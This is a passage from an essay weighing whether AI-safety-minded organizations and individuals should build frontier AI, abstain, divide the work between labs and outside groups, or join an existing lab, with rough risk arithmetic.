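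Much also depends on how strict the rule is. Another writer proposed that no one should build a system with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. A builder who accepts a 15% risk accepts 150,000 times that limit. A less strict rule would let a company take the risk only with public permission, such as a license from an elected government. Amodei's proposal to let the American government block dangerous training runs is a step toward such a rule, though that government can't consent for the rest of the world.

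### Dividing the work

Another objection is that the field as a whole doesn't have to choose between building and abstaining. Some organizations can build while others evaluate, campaign or advise governments, depending on what each does well. Labs need people who will put safety research into practice, and outsiders need to check the labs' claims. The two groups may even help each other. For example, a legislature that hears a demand for a complete halt may then see a builder's proposal for mandatory testing as moderate.

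The same beliefs can favor building for one organization and abstaining for another, if each asks what it would add to the field as it is now. The first safety-focused company at the frontier can show that a precaution is practical, while a second would mostly repeat the demonstration and add another competitor. So someone could think that Anthropic does more good than harm and still oppose a new company founded on the same argument.

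The main reply is that talent and money are limited. If 1,000 people had the right skills and 900 of them worked in the labs, moving 100 out would double the outside group and shrink the labs' group by only a ninth. That is a good reason to move if outside work lacks people, but a poor one if it mostly lacks access. The labs can also outbid everyone else, so where people work depends more on salaries than on where they are most useful.

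Builders and abstainers can also make each other's work harder. Campaigners for a halt have to explain why respected safety researchers work for the companies building frontier AI. A builder that asks for rules has to defend its own part in speeding up AI development. And anyone who thinks building is wrong in itself won't accept a division of labor in which some organizations build and others abstain.

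The same question would arise after a successful pause. In another online discussion, one participant thought a lab that had helped win a pause should concentrate on keeping it in place and let others do the safety research, because its staff's habits and business deals would push them to resume development. Another replied that those staff would know the latest models better than anyone else and would be the best people to work on urgent problems. Both could be right, in which case the researchers should probably take their knowledge to new institutions.

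### Joining a lab

Joining a lab is a different decision from founding one. A founder adds a competitor, raises new money and may push every rival to hurry. A new employee joins a company that will exist anyway, and often takes a job that someone else with similar skills would have filled. A person can therefore consistently believe that a lab should never have started and still work there.

A person's job matters more than which lab employs them. Suppose a safety researcher lowers the risk from a lab's own system by a hundredth of a percentage point. If that system has a 25% chance of deciding the outcome, the total risk falls by 0.0025 percentage points, which is 200,000 lives in expectation with eight billion people alive. An engineer who makes training faster may raise the risk by as much. The two jobs aren't always easy to tell apart, as the history of reinforcement learning from human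 feedback shows.

Critics of joining also doubt that a junior employee would see the most important evidence, since labs restrict it to senior staff as the stakes rise. Someone who plans to raise the alarm may be able to do so only once, and may wait too long for proof that would convince outsiders. But an individual can keep a promise to leave more easily than a company can, because an employee who quits may lose shares and friends but doesn't have to cancel billions of dollars in contracts or persuade a board.
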